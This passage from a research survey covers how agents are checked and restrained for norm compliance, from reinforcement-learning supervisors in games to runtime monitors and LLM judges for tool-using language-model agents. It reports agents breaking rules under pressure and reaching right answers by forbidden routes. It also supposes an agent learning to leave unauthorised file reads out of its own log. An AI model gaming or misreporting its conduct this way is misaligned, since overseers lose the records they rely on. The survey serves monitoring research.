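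These results matter most to someone who certifies a process before anyone uses it, because a certificate covers future runs. An auditor examines only recorded runs, so for a company with a hundred thousand recorded cases, the auditor repeats a short computation a hundred thousand times, however many other routes the process would have allowed. A single violating trace proves that a process is not fully compliant, and anyone can check that trace quickly. No comparably short proof is known for showing that a process has no violating trace.

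An auditor loses part of this advantage when facts are missing. If a record doesn't show whether 20 facts were true, it is compatible with more than a million traces. When the obligations concern single facts and the gaps are independent of each other, the checker can still look for a possible violation of each obligation separately. But if an obligation contains an arbitrary formula over the missing facts, deciding whether the agent complied in every one of those traces is again the tautology problem. Full reconstruction also takes a lot of computation, because it has to consider combinations of unseen actions. The approximate method avoids this by considering one agent at a time, so it misses some violations.

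## What happens when the check is used to train or restrain an agent

Checking a finished run comes too late to prevent a violation, but the same reasoning can be used to train or restrain the agent. Most experiments on this use reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the *reward*, after each one. Over many attempts, it learns to estimate the total reward it can expect from each action in each state, usually giving later rewards less weight. Its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, is then to take the action with the highest estimate.

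A program can use a compliance check to restrain a trained agent while it runs, by removing the actions that would violate a norm and letting the agent choose among the rest. It can also use the check during training, by imposing a penalty (a negative reward) for each violation so that the agent learns to avoid violations.

### Filtering out forbidden actions

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a filter on defeasible deontic logic, the logic behind Governatori's checker. Governatori was one of the authors. Their *normative supervisor* does the following at each step:

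1. It translates the current state into facts.
2. It passes the facts and the norms to SPINdle, a theorem prover for this logic, which derives what is obligatory and what is forbidden.
3. It removes every forbidden action and, if some action is obligatory, every other action too.
4. It hands the remaining actions to the agent, which takes the one with the highest estimate.

When no action remains, the supervisor looks for the "lesser evil". For each action, it runs the prover again on the assumption that the action is obligatory, then computes a score, which is the number of rules that apply minus the number that are defeated. The agent chooses among the actions with the highest score.

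Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze, earning 10 points for each food pellet and losing 1 point per time step. The player also gains 500 points for eating all the pellets, or loses 500 for running into a ghost. After eating one of two "power pellets", the player can eat the ghosts for 200 points each, which the "vegan" norm forbids.

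Pac-Man's only actions are moving in one of four directions and stopping, so the rules have to specify when one of these counts as eating. Moving north, for instance, counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is edible and at most one cell away from the cell to the north. This rule is deliberately cautious, because the ghost moves at the same time and may go elsewhere.

Of the two trained policies, the "safe" one had learned to avoid all ghosts, and the "hungry" one had learned to eat them when it could. A "vegetarian" norm forbids eating the blue ghost but not the others. Each row of the table covers 100 games.

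| Policy | Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | none | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry | none | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe | vegan | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | vegan | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry | vegetarian | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry | vegetarian, plus a rule against risky spots | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

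The filter reduced the number of ghosts the hungry policy ate in 100 games from 170 to zero. The policy's average score fell by 292 points, less than the roughly 340 that the ghosts had been worth.

The smaller differences mean little. In the vegetarian games, Pac-Man ate a single blue ghost. The supervisor's logs showed how such violations could happen. Pac-Man could be cornered, or could reach a power pellet and a ghost in the same move, in which case the ghost was not yet edible when the supervisor checked. Neufeld and colleagues therefore added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from four risky spots, and the next 100 games contained no violation. The drop from one ghost to none is weak evidence that the rule helped, because a true rate of up to about three violations in 100 games would be compatible with seeing none. The logs are better evidence, because they show why the violations occurred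 and the rule addresses that cause.

### Training on the prover's verdicts

A filter doesn't change the agent's plans. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route uses a private road. The filter stops the car only when it reaches that road, so the car has to turn round. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. A car that had learned the norms along with the route would have gone another way.

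*Norm-guided* reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, is meant to achieve this. The agent learns two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations. For the second, it receives −1 whenever an action violates at least one norm. It then picks the action with the highest estimated reward from those with the best violation estimate. The size of the penalty doesn't matter, because no amount of reward can outweigh a violation.

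This worked for simple prohibitions but failed on contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld shows the failure in a game, the Travelling Merchant. A merchant crosses a small map, collecting wood and ore to sell at a market on the far side. Bandits attack in dangerous areas. The merchant can fight and keep its goods, negotiate by unloading them, or try to escape, which usually fails.

Under the "pacifist" norms, the merchant must not enter a dangerous area and must negotiate if it comes under attack in one. The merchant has to pass through one dangerous area near the start, but it can avoid a second by taking a less profitable route. Complying as far as possible therefore means unloading in the first area and staying out of the second.

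After norm-guided training, the merchant stayed out of the second area but fought in the first. The table shows why.

| Action in the first area | Obligations violated | Penalty | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| fight | stay out; negotiate | −1 | kept |
| unload | stay out | −1 | lost |

The merchant violates the prohibition just by being there, so every action gets the same −1 penalty. The reward therefore determines the choice, and it favours fighting. Strong compliance has the same problem, and an agent trained on it learns that once it has broken one rule, breaking another brings no further penalty.

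Neufeld fixes this with *violation counting*. The agent still starts with the actions that have the best estimate for future violations. Among those, it keeps the ones that violate the fewest obligations at the current step, and only then considers the reward. Fighting violates two obligations and unloading violates one, so the merchant unloads. In the experiment, it did so and still avoided the second area.

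To count violations, Neufeld also had to redefine them. The 2021 supervisor removed only actions it could prove forbidden, which causes a problem when a duty can be fulfilled in several ways. Suppose singing to the bandits also counted as negotiating. The old version would have to derive a duty to unload and a duty to sing, which conflict because the merchant can do only one thing at a time. Under the new definition, a violation occurs when the prover can derive that something is obligatory but cannot derive that it is the case. This again compares Force with State, and it lets either action fulfil the duty.

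In a second experiment, the map had four dangerous areas. The merchant could avoid the second one, but only by taking a route that led through two more. It entered the second area, unloading its goods whenever it was attacked, and so broke the prohibition once to avoid breaking it twice later.

Neufeld presents this as an advantage, and for a merchant it probably is. It is less appealing when each violation wrongs a different person. If the customer-service agent read one customer's file without a ticket to avoid having to read two others later, the first customer could still complain. A filter that checks only the current step would have stopped the agent from reading that first file.

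Training minimises the number of *steps* that contain a violation rather than the total number of violations, so a step that breaks five norms weighs no more than a step that breaks one, unless the two are otherwise tied. Later steps also weigh less. If the weight falls by a tenth with each step, two violations ten and eleven steps ahead have a combined weight of only 0.66, and the agent would accept both to avoid one now.

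Running a theorem prover at every step of training is slow, so Neufeld computes a table in advance that gives the number of violations for every action and every combination of the facts that the norms mention. Building the table took about half a second for the pacifist norms, and using it cut training time by more than 99 per cent. But the table doubles in size with each additional fact, so 20 facts would mean more than a million combinations for each action.

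### The same norms as temporal formulas

In an earlier study, *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni used the Merchant game to compare the supervisor with temporal logic. They wrote a program that turns defeasible rules into linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas. It goes through every combination of facts, uses the prover to find the ones that violate a norm, and produces a formula that is true only if the agent never enters such a state. The formulas describe only states, so the program represents an action by the facts before and after it.

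This approach is appealing because engineers already have methods for making learning agents satisfy LTL formulas. One method, *shielding*, computes in advance which actions risk violating a formula and blocks them.

| Norms | The formula requires | Best path under the formula | Path with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up wood only when carrying none | the same | picks up wood once | the same |
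| Fell trees and pick up wood only when carrying none | nearly the same | fells one tree | the same |
| Pacifist, strong compliance | never enter a dangerous area | cannot leave home | unloads in the first area, avoids the second |
| Pacifist, weak compliance | give up all goods when in a dangerous area | goes through both areas, unloading | unloads in the first area, avoids the second |

The second row includes the word "nearly" because the formula describes felling a tree as going from a state with a tree to a state with wood. If wood already lay in the next cell, walking there would look the same as felling a tree, and the formula would forbid a merchant carrying wood from taking that step.

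The pacifist rows show a deeper problem, which Neufeld and colleagues prove is general. Adding a contrary-to-duty obligation to a formula that demands strong compliance changes nothing, because a run without violations never triggers that obligation. If the formula demands weak compliance, the primary duty usually adds nothing, because fulfilling the contrary-to-duty obligation is always enough to comply.

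The same is true of the customer-service agent's formulas. Because *Ticket* implies *Repair*, requiring both is the same as requiring *Ticket*. An agent restrained by *Ticket* gets no guidance after it reads a file without authorisation, while an agent restrained by *Repair* may read any file as long as it sends a notice. The company wants the agent to satisfy *Ticket* whenever it can, and *Repair* when it can't. Somebody has to express that preference by ranking the formulas or setting a penalty for violating each one.

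For the temporal side of the comparison, Neufeld and colleagues did not train or run an agent with a shield, because the shielding tool was still under development. Instead, they chose the best paths under each formula by hand. This hardly affects the pacifist result, which follows from the formulas themselves, but it leaves open how well a shielded agent would have learned.

They also contribute a short proof to the dispute that began with the privacy act. It shows that an LTL formula can't behave like "it is obligatory that" under negation, although it can sort runs into compliant and non-compliant ones. Suppose an LTL formula φ represented an obligation and was true of exactly the runs that comply with it. Then ¬φ would have to represent the absence of that obligation, which is a permission, and be true of exactly the runs that comply with the permission. But no run can violate a permission,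 so ¬φ would be true of every run, including those of which φ is true, which is a contradiction.

### Putting a price on each formula

Giving each formula its own penalty avoids the problem with the pacifist norms. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts the *restraining bolt*, a technique named after a device that keeps robots obedient in *Star Wars*. In the original version, by De Giacomo and others, the agent earns an extra reward whenever its run so far satisfies an LTLf formula. An automaton for the formula runs alongside the agent, and the agent learns what to do for each combination of a state of the world and a mode of the automaton. It can therefore take earlier events into account, such as a reading that still requires a notice.

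Rewarding compliance is a mistake when norms are conditional. A run satisfies "if you are at a tree, don't fell it" at every step where the agent is not at a tree. The agent is therefore rewarded at those steps whatever it does, and it can collect more reward by taking longer.

Neufeld and colleagues work this out for a small map with one tree, one rock and one dangerous area. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it delivers. Let *r* be the reward per step for complying with the ban on felling. Rewards lose a tenth of their weight with each step into the future. The merchant leaves the tree alone only if *r* is more than 103.1. But it can also stay in the dangerous area and keep trying to escape, collecting *r* each time, until the game stops it after 15 attempts and deducts 50 points. It prefers to finish its journey only if *r* is less than 60.0, so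 no value of *r* satisfies both conditions.

*Normative restraining bolts* reverse the scheme. The formulas describe violations, and each carries a penalty. When no norm applies, nothing happens. This resembles Anderson's definition of obligation in terms of violation. For the types of obligation from Governatori's table, the violation formulas are:

| Type | Violation formula |
|---|---|
| Punctual | F(trigger ∧ ¬content) |
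| Achievement | F(trigger ∧ (¬content U deadline)) |
| Maintenance | F(trigger ∧ (¬deadline U ¬content)) |

A formula of the form F*p* stays true once *p* has happened, so the automaton must reset after each violation. Otherwise the merchant would have no reason to avoid the second dangerous area after entering the first. To allow an exception, the designer adds a formula for the permitted case with a reward that cancels the penalty.

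### How large the penalties must be

The earlier method always puts norms first, but a restraining bolt adds penalties and rewards together, so what the agent does depends on the size of each penalty. An invented calculation for the customer-service agent illustrates this.

Suppose that reading a file at once, without waiting for a ticket, saves time worth 4 points, and that sending a notice costs 1 point. Let *p* be the penalty for violating *Ticket* and *q* the penalty for violating *Notice*, and leave suspension and the reduced weight of later rewards aside. The agent's options are then worth:

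- 0 if it waits for a ticket;
- 4 − 1 − *p* if it reads at once and notifies the customer;
- 4 − *p* − *q* if it reads at once and stays silent.

| *p* | *q* | Wait | Read and notify | Read and stay silent | Choice if it can wait | Choice if it must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −2 | −6 | waits | notifies |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −3 | reads and notifies | notifies |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | waits | stays silent |
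| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | reads and stays silent | stays silent |

Only the first row gives the behaviour that Norm 1 calls for. This requires *p* to be more than 3, the gain from reading early net of the notice's cost, and *q* to be more than 1, the cost of the notice. In the second row, *p* is too small to deter the agent, so it violates the norm and compensates every time. In the third row, *q* is too small, but the agent looks perfectly compliant until circumstances force it to read without a ticket.

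In the Merchant game, Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties at 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload when attacked there. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant unloaded in the first area and avoided the second. The penalty for violating the contrary-to-duty obligation to unload is 24 times the other penalty because the merchant loses all its goods by unloading but only a few resources by avoiding the second area.

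They found these numbers by trial and error, which becomes harder with every norm. In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, showed how to calculate them. (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a separate estimate for each of several goals.) The designer only ranks the norms by priority. The method then proceeds in three stages:

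1. It finds every policy that would be best under some choice of penalties, and works out the expected reward and the expected violations of each norm under that policy.
2. It selects the policy with the fewest expected violations of the highest-ranked norm. If several are tied, it compares them on the next norm, and so on.
3. It calculates the smallest penalties, in total, under which the selected policy beats all the others.

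For the pacifist norms, the calculated penalties were 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the values chosen by hand. The merchant again unloaded in the first area and avoided the second. The smallest sufficient penalty isn't necessarily the best one, because an agent's estimates are never exact. If the penalty is just above the threshold, a small error could make violating the norm look worthwhile.

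In another experiment, the merchant had two conflicting norms. It had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, stay out of dangerous areas. With only the second norm, it circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it went through the first dangerous area, avoided the second and arrived in time. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm had the smaller penalty. A penalty only has to outweigh what the agent would gain from the violation, so its size is a poor measure of how serious the violation is.

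Because the agent keeps a separate estimate for each norm, a designer can also switch norms on and off without retraining it. In a third experiment, a permission to fell one tree took effect after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, felled the second and left the rest standing.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that an agent that learns the best policy under these penalties minimises violations in order of priority, though later violations again count for less. The method needs a lot of computing time. The calculation for the sunset norm took about two and a half hours on a server for a map of a few dozen cells. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare grows exponentially with the number of states, and each norm multiplies the number of states by the number of modes in its automaton. With a ten-step deadline, *Repair* alone could multiply the number of states by about two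 thousand.

### Asking what the rewards imply

All the methods so far start from the norms and try to change the agent. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead start from the agent's rewards and work out which obligations those rewards imply. In their *expected act utilitarian* deontic logic, an agent ought to ensure *A* if every action with the highest expected value guarantees *A*.

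This definition applies to a single decision and does not assume that the agent will choose well afterwards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add *strategic* obligations, which exist when every optimal policy guarantees *A*. These suit a trained agent better, because such an agent normally follows one policy throughout.

In one example, a drone carries hazardous biological material across a city to a hospital. It receives 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. Wind makes each move fail 30 per cent of the time. The designers also want the drone to avoid a playground in at least 75 per cent of its possible runs. A model checker checks whether the drone has this strategic obligation, given its rewards. If not, a second algorithm adjusts the policy step by step until it meets the requirement, while keeping the expected reward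 as high as possible. The model checker can handle models with tens of thousands of states.

The logic evaluates obligations at a particular moment, so we can test contrary-to-duty obligations directly by putting the agent in the violating state and working out what it ought to do from there. For the merchant, the model would start in a dangerous area, under attack, and we would check whether every optimal policy unloads. Not every optimal policy does so with only the game's own rewards, since fighting is more profitable, but they all do with a sufficient penalty for not unloading. The test doesn't depend on how or how often the agent gets into the dangerous area, whereas an auditor can examine the response to a violation only if the agent has committed one.

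However, "ought" has an unusual meaning in this logic. A merchant whose rewards favour fighting *ought* to fight, regardless of the norms. A designer can use the result to check whether the agent's incentives agree with a norm, but the norm has to come from somewhere else.

### A robot that predicts its violations

The rules of Pac-Man determine what a move north will lead to, but a robot has to predict the effects of its actions. Waldner and colleagues use a simulated arm that pushes a cube across a grid with a forbidden centre cell. The arm makes its predictions with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the camera will show after a given push. It plans up to three pushes ahead, makes the first and plans again.

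Waldner and colleagues compared three versions of the arm, which differ in how they treat a push that the model predicts will break the law. The first ignores the law. The law-abiding version discards the push, as the normative supervisor would. The third, which they call "deviant", penalises the violation by the equivalent of half a cell's width of progress towards the goal, and accepts the push if it gains more than that.

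The law-abiding version kept the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7 per cent of 400 episodes, 5.9 times as often as the version that ignored the law, and reached the goal in 66.2 per cent. The other two versions reached the goal far more often than they obeyed the law. The penalty was evidently too low to keep the deviant version from breaking the law, as in the second row of the customer-service table.

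The filter discarded every predicted violation, but the cube still entered forbidden cells in a third of all episodes, so some of the predictions must have been wrong. When Waldner and colleagues added a safety margin to allow for errors in perception, compliance rose to 88.7 per cent, and the arm also reached the goal more often. Obeying the rules helped the arm finish the task because an unlawful visit to the centre can turn a sign red, which freezes the arm.

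The arm handles the duty to repair a violation differently from the merchant. Once the cube is in the centre cell unlawfully, the reparation chain changes the arm's goal to the nearest legal cell. The arm doesn't need to have learned that compensating is worthwhile, because the reasoner sets the planner's next goal. In one experiment, a new rule took effect at the third step and required the cube to return to its starting cell, which put the arm in violation. The duty to leave the centre cell brought the arm back into compliance without reducing its success rate.

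This flexibility comes from replanning at every step, so the reasoner must keep running. A merchant trained with penalties, by contrast, can act without the prover once training is over.

### What small simulated worlds can show

A small world is enough to show that a method can fail. The merchant that fights in the first dangerous area shows that penalising every violation equally doesn't teach an agent to compensate. The calculation with *r* shows that rewarding compliance can fail too.

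Successes in such a world are weaker evidence. The Merchant studies report the path the agent took after training on one or two small maps for each set of norms. They don't give success rates over many maps, so it is unclear how often the methods would fail on others. The agents also learn by trying every action in every state many times, which is possible with a few thousand states but not with all the situations a customer-service agent could meet. Neufeld and colleagues suggest neural networks as the next step, since these can generalise to new states, but their guarantee would probably not hold in full with that change.

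The games also make compensation unusually easy to learn. The map forces the merchant through a dangerous area in every episode, so the merchant gets thousands of chances to learn that unloading is better than fighting. An agent that rarely violates its norms has few chances to learn how to respond to a violation, so its response may be close to random. Designers could start some training episodes just after a violation, for the same reason that it makes sense to begin a model check there.

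The agents in these experiments also don't control the evidence about their own conduct. The game tracks whether the merchant is in a dangerous area, and the merchant cannot hide this. If the trace came from the customer-service agent's own log, the agent could avoid the penalty for each *recorded* unauthorised reading by leaving out the log entry, and training would reinforce this. An error in a norm's formula would have a similar effect. An auditor who used *Repair* would only be lenient towards run F, but an agent trained on *Repair* could learn to read files in pairs, because one notice covers both.

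## Checking the runs of language-model agents

Neufeld's merchant had only a few possible actions, and the game recorded each one as a fact. An agent built on a large language model works with text. It acts through *tool calls*, in which it names a program, such as one that opens a customer's file, and writes its arguments. A checker has to turn this text into facts before it can apply a norm.

### What the trace contains

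Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record four items for each tool call: the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the run. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, also record the messages between user and agent, and two events that matter in data protection law: a person's consent and a person's request for erasure. If the customer-service agent worked this way, run B might leave the following trace:

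| Call | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find ticket | customer 118 | none open |
| 2 | read file | customer 118 | the file |
| 3 | write log | customer 118, "file read" | done |
| 4 | notify | customer 118, text of the notice | accepted by the mail server |

A program can check many duties directly from such a record, including those about the order, number and arguments of calls. The arguments also prevent a notice to one customer from counting for a reading of another's file, which the bare fact "notify" allowed. Run F remains difficult because both of its readings have the same argument, so the checker would have to match each notice with a particular reading by its position.

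Deadlines need more care than before. Each call is a separate step, so the agent cannot read and log at the same step, and Norm 2 would have to require the log entry as the next call. The record has no entries for periods when the agent does nothing, so "within two steps" would mean "within the next two calls", and an agent that stopped making calls would never miss the deadline. The record therefore needs clock times as well.

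Other duties depend on what a text means, such as whether a message discloses someone's address or whether an email counts as marketing. For these, a program or a second language model has to label each event.

A list of calls also doesn't show that the agent had permission to make them. *Proof of Execution* (2026) makes this point about the common tracing tools that engineers use for debugging. In the table, the failed search for a ticket shows that the reading was unauthorised. If the run hadn't recorded that search, an auditor would need the ticket system's own records. *Proof of Execution* also reports that FINRA, which supervises American brokers, released an annual oversight report in December 2025 that was its first to discuss supervision and record-keeping for agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

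### Blocking a call before it runs

C-Trace, the system that Kahani and colleagues built, intercepts every message and tool call. It labels each one with the kinds of personal data it carries and the purposes it serves, then checks four duties from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation:

- The agent may process personal data for a purpose only after the person has consented to that purpose. Some purposes, such as customer support, are exempt.
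- Every purpose must be one that the company has declared.
- A tool call may carry only the kinds of data necessary for its purpose.
- After a person has asked for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's identity.

Suppose a user writes in a chat that she agreed yesterday to receive marketing, and the agent tries to send her a marketing email. C-Trace blocks the call because only the company's own consent system can create a consent event. Blocked calls remain in a separate audit record. C-Trace can also remove unnecessary data from a call and check the call again.

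Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents, for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. They set up the agents never to refuse a request, so that only the monitor could prevent a violation. Each agent went through 400 dialogues written to induce a violation. Without a monitor, the shopping agent broke the consent rule in all 100 dialogues that targeted this rule. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for personal data in one message at a time, let 98 per cent of these violations through, since it keeps no record of who has consented. C-Trace let none through on any of the four agents and raised no false alarms.

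That perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the labels were exact and the program that counted successful attacks read the same trace and policy as the monitor. Kahani and colleagues regard it as a check of the logic rather than a forecast for real use. They learned more by corrupting the labels. Deleting labels made the monitor miss violations, and adding wrong ones made it raise false alarms. The table gives the worst result for any agent and duty.

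| Share of labels deleted or added | Violations missed | False alarms in harmless dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

The labels therefore matter far more than the formulas. Kahani and colleagues wrote the same policy in three languages, and the versions agreed on every trace used to compare them.

AgentLTL adds quantifiers, such as "for every file the agent read", to the operators of LTLf. The same constraints can score a finished run or check each call before the tool executes it. Only some constraints can block a call. "Never call this tool" can, but a violation of "eventually cite a source" can't be established until the run ends, because the agent might still cite one.

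Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of task, such as fetching a list, processing every item and adding up the results. The tools have meaningless names and do simple arithmetic, so the agent can succeed only by following the instructions. For each task, a program carries out the procedure once and derives six layers of constraints from that run. The last column gives the share of checks that the worst and the best model passed without any enforcement.

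| Layer | What it checks | Weight | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agent took the right branch and not the forbidden one | 2 | 65–100% |
| 2 | arguments that the instructions state directly | 1.5 | 74–100% |
| 3 | the order of the whole sequence of calls | 4 | 11–69% |
| 4 | the order within particular pairs of calls | 3 | 14–81% |
| 5 | how often the agent called each tool | 3 | 86–98% |
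| 6 | exact arguments, including values computed on the way | 1 | 68–100% |

A run's compliance score is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies divided by the total weight of all the constraints. Constraints on exact arguments have low weights because one early arithmetic error would make every later value wrong.

The harness around the agent enforces these constraints in one of two ways. Under *block-and-warn*, it refuses a violating call and explains why, but if the agent immediately repeats the call exactly, the harness treats this as a deliberate override and allows it. Under *soft-block*, there is no override, and the run ends after three violations of the same constraint. Each model made 360 runs per setting.

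| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models, and the average across all seven rose from 0.76 to 0.85. Average accuracy, the share of final answers that were correct, rose by only 0.019.

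Average compliance was slightly lower with soft-block than with no enforcement. Soft-block was the worst setting for three models (the paper's text gives four, but its table shows three) and the best for one, Qwen3.5-397B. Elkoussy and Perez admit that they can't yet predict when enforcement will help. They attribute the poor results to the agent being unable to recover from its mistakes once its run has ended. Ending the run would also stop an agent from carrying out compensating duties. If a harness shut down the customer-service agent straight after an unauthorised reading, somebody else would have to notify the customer.

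Training a small model with the compliance score as half of the reward raised its accuracy on the benchmark from 13 to 57 per cent and its compliance from 0.56 to 0.78.

### Right answers by the wrong route

An agent's answers alone do not show whether it complied with its obligations. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94 per cent of its runs but passed only 15 per cent of the checks on the whole sequence of calls. If each run contains one such check, at least 79 per cent of its runs reached the right answer with the calls out of order. Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance score of 0.874, but only 43 per cent of its answers were correct.

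How much the wrong order matters depends on the task. Models often batched calls that they had been instructed to make one after another, which does no harm with arithmetic tools. Elkoussy and Perez have more serious cases in mind, such as a medical agent that recommends a drug without checking whether it is safe for the patient. A score derived from one model run can't show whether a shortcut is harmless or dangerous, so whoever sets the weights has to make that distinction.

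In a second experiment, closer to ordinary work, three models answered 160 questions about where a function or class is defined in 16 public Python projects, using tools to list and read files. The constraint required every name and path in the answer to appear in the output of some tool. With a normal prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in about half of its runs, but none of those correct answers met the constraint. The models probably remembered popular projects from their training. Across the three models, the share of correct answers fell from 52 per cent for the best-known projects to 24 per cent for the least known, though the projects also differed in size and complexity.

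Agents may also take shortcuts because someone pressures them to. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MAC-Bench, a benchmark that puts agents under such pressure. One language model turned legal texts and security standards, including the EU AI Act, into 847 "atomic rules" that a program can check. Other models wrote scenarios around the rules and built simulated databases, servers and file systems that log everything the agents do. In a typical scenario, a supposed chief executive demands a report immediately, and the quickest way to produce it breaks a rule.

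An auditor then goes through the whole trace. It is either a set of fixed checks or a language model acting as a judge, and for each applicable rule it decides whether the agents broke it. Every rule has a weight for its severity. For one run, the violation score is

(weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all applicable rules)

and the *compliance rate* is one minus the average of this score. A compliance rate of 35 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 35 per cent of the runs were compliant. It means that the broken rules carried 65 per cent of the weight in an average run.

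Zhao and colleagues tested twelve models in teams of agents, under pressure from authority and urgency together. These are six of them:

| Model | Tasks completed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini-3 | 97.1% | 28.4% |
| Claude-3.5 | 94.5% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude-3 | 91.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.3% | 18.2% |

No model got above 52.1 per cent. Pressure from authority alone cut the average compliance rate of six models from 97 to 48 per cent.

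Compliance also varied with how the agents were organised. With GPT-4o as the model throughout, a single agent that alternated between reasoning and acting had a compliance rate of 72.1 per cent, compared with 38.5 per cent for a hierarchical team. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to diffusion of responsibility, since each member of the team sees only its own part of the job. That is plausible, but the frameworks also differ in their prompts and other ways, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

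The results don't include an error rate for the auditor, which matters because a language model wrote the rules and another may have judged the runs. In the scenarios without pressure, compliance rates were between 94 and 99 per cent, so the auditor can't have raised many false alarms there. It is not known how many violations it missed, or how well it performed on the more complicated traces produced under pressure.

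### Monitors and language models as judges

A language model can read a norm in plain English and a log in any format, so using one as the judge removes the need for formulas and labels. He et al. explored detecting norm violations this way. Slavkovik, Yu et al. (2026) consider the approach promising in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, now that agents need oversight on a large scale. Other studies have measured where such judges go wrong.

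Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, compared judges with their own system, TRAC. In TRAC, a language model labels each step with the facts that hold there, and a formal monitor then applies the norms by progression, rewriting each norm's formula after every step. The logs came from agents that delivered packages, cooked a meal or did a simple science experiment in simulated worlds. The norms concerned order and timing, for example requiring that one package be delivered before another.

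TRAC with a small model as labeller found violations more reliably than the largest models did as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the correct verdicts came from the same monitor with perfect labels, so TRAC could only go wrong through its labels. One version of the test made the comparison fairer by giving the judges the perfect labels too, but this didn't reliably improve their verdicts. Their main difficulty was evidently keeping track of events over time rather than recognising them.

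Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial logs in which every step mentions an animal, a shape, a colour and a number. The simplest question was whether event A occurs and event B occurs at some later step. Smaller models began to make mistakes when A and B were about ten steps apart, and with longer gaps they did little better than guessing. The best models stayed accurate on this question with gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy fell when the formula was more complex. Accuracy also fell when there were more norms to check at once or more facts at each step. Better models will probably be able to handle harder cases. The tests also did not allow the models to write and run their own programs, which would be an obvious remedy.

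The C-Trace study also tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The model was given the text of the law and 251 transcripts with known violations, and its verdicts matched the fixed checks on 88 per cent of the transcripts. The match was 100 per cent for erasure but only 71 per cent for consent, where people might also disagree about what requires consent. The judge flagged 4 per cent of the harmless transcripts.

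These rates matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain a violation. A judge with those error rates would find 88 of them but also flag 396 compliant runs, so more than four out of five flags would be wrong. With its worst rates at 10 per cent label noise, C-Trace would also find 88 but would flag 1,584 compliant runs. However, it names the event and the rule for each flag, which makes a false alarm quicker to dismiss.

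Two checkers can also agree often just because both reject most answers. Elkoussy and Perez had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge whether the tool outputs supported the answers about the Python projects, and its verdicts matched their formal check in 77.6 per cent of traces. But the judge accepted only 6.4 per cent of the answers and the formal check 20.9 per cent, so they would have agreed about 75 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.09 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement.

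The percentages that Elkoussy and Perez report don't fit their conclusion that the judge treats passing the formal check as necessary but not sufficient. Those percentages imply that the judge and the formal check both accepted the answer in only about 2.5 per cent of traces, so the formal check must have rejected more than half of the answers that the judge accepted. The two seem to measure different things, perhaps because only the formal check looks for exact strings.

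TRAC's division of labour looks like the best choice where norms concern order, deadlines or earlier events. A language model is still the natural tool for deciding whether a message amounts to an apology, but it shouldn't also be relied on to track, over 300 steps, that an apology is due.

### What a verdict tells an overseer

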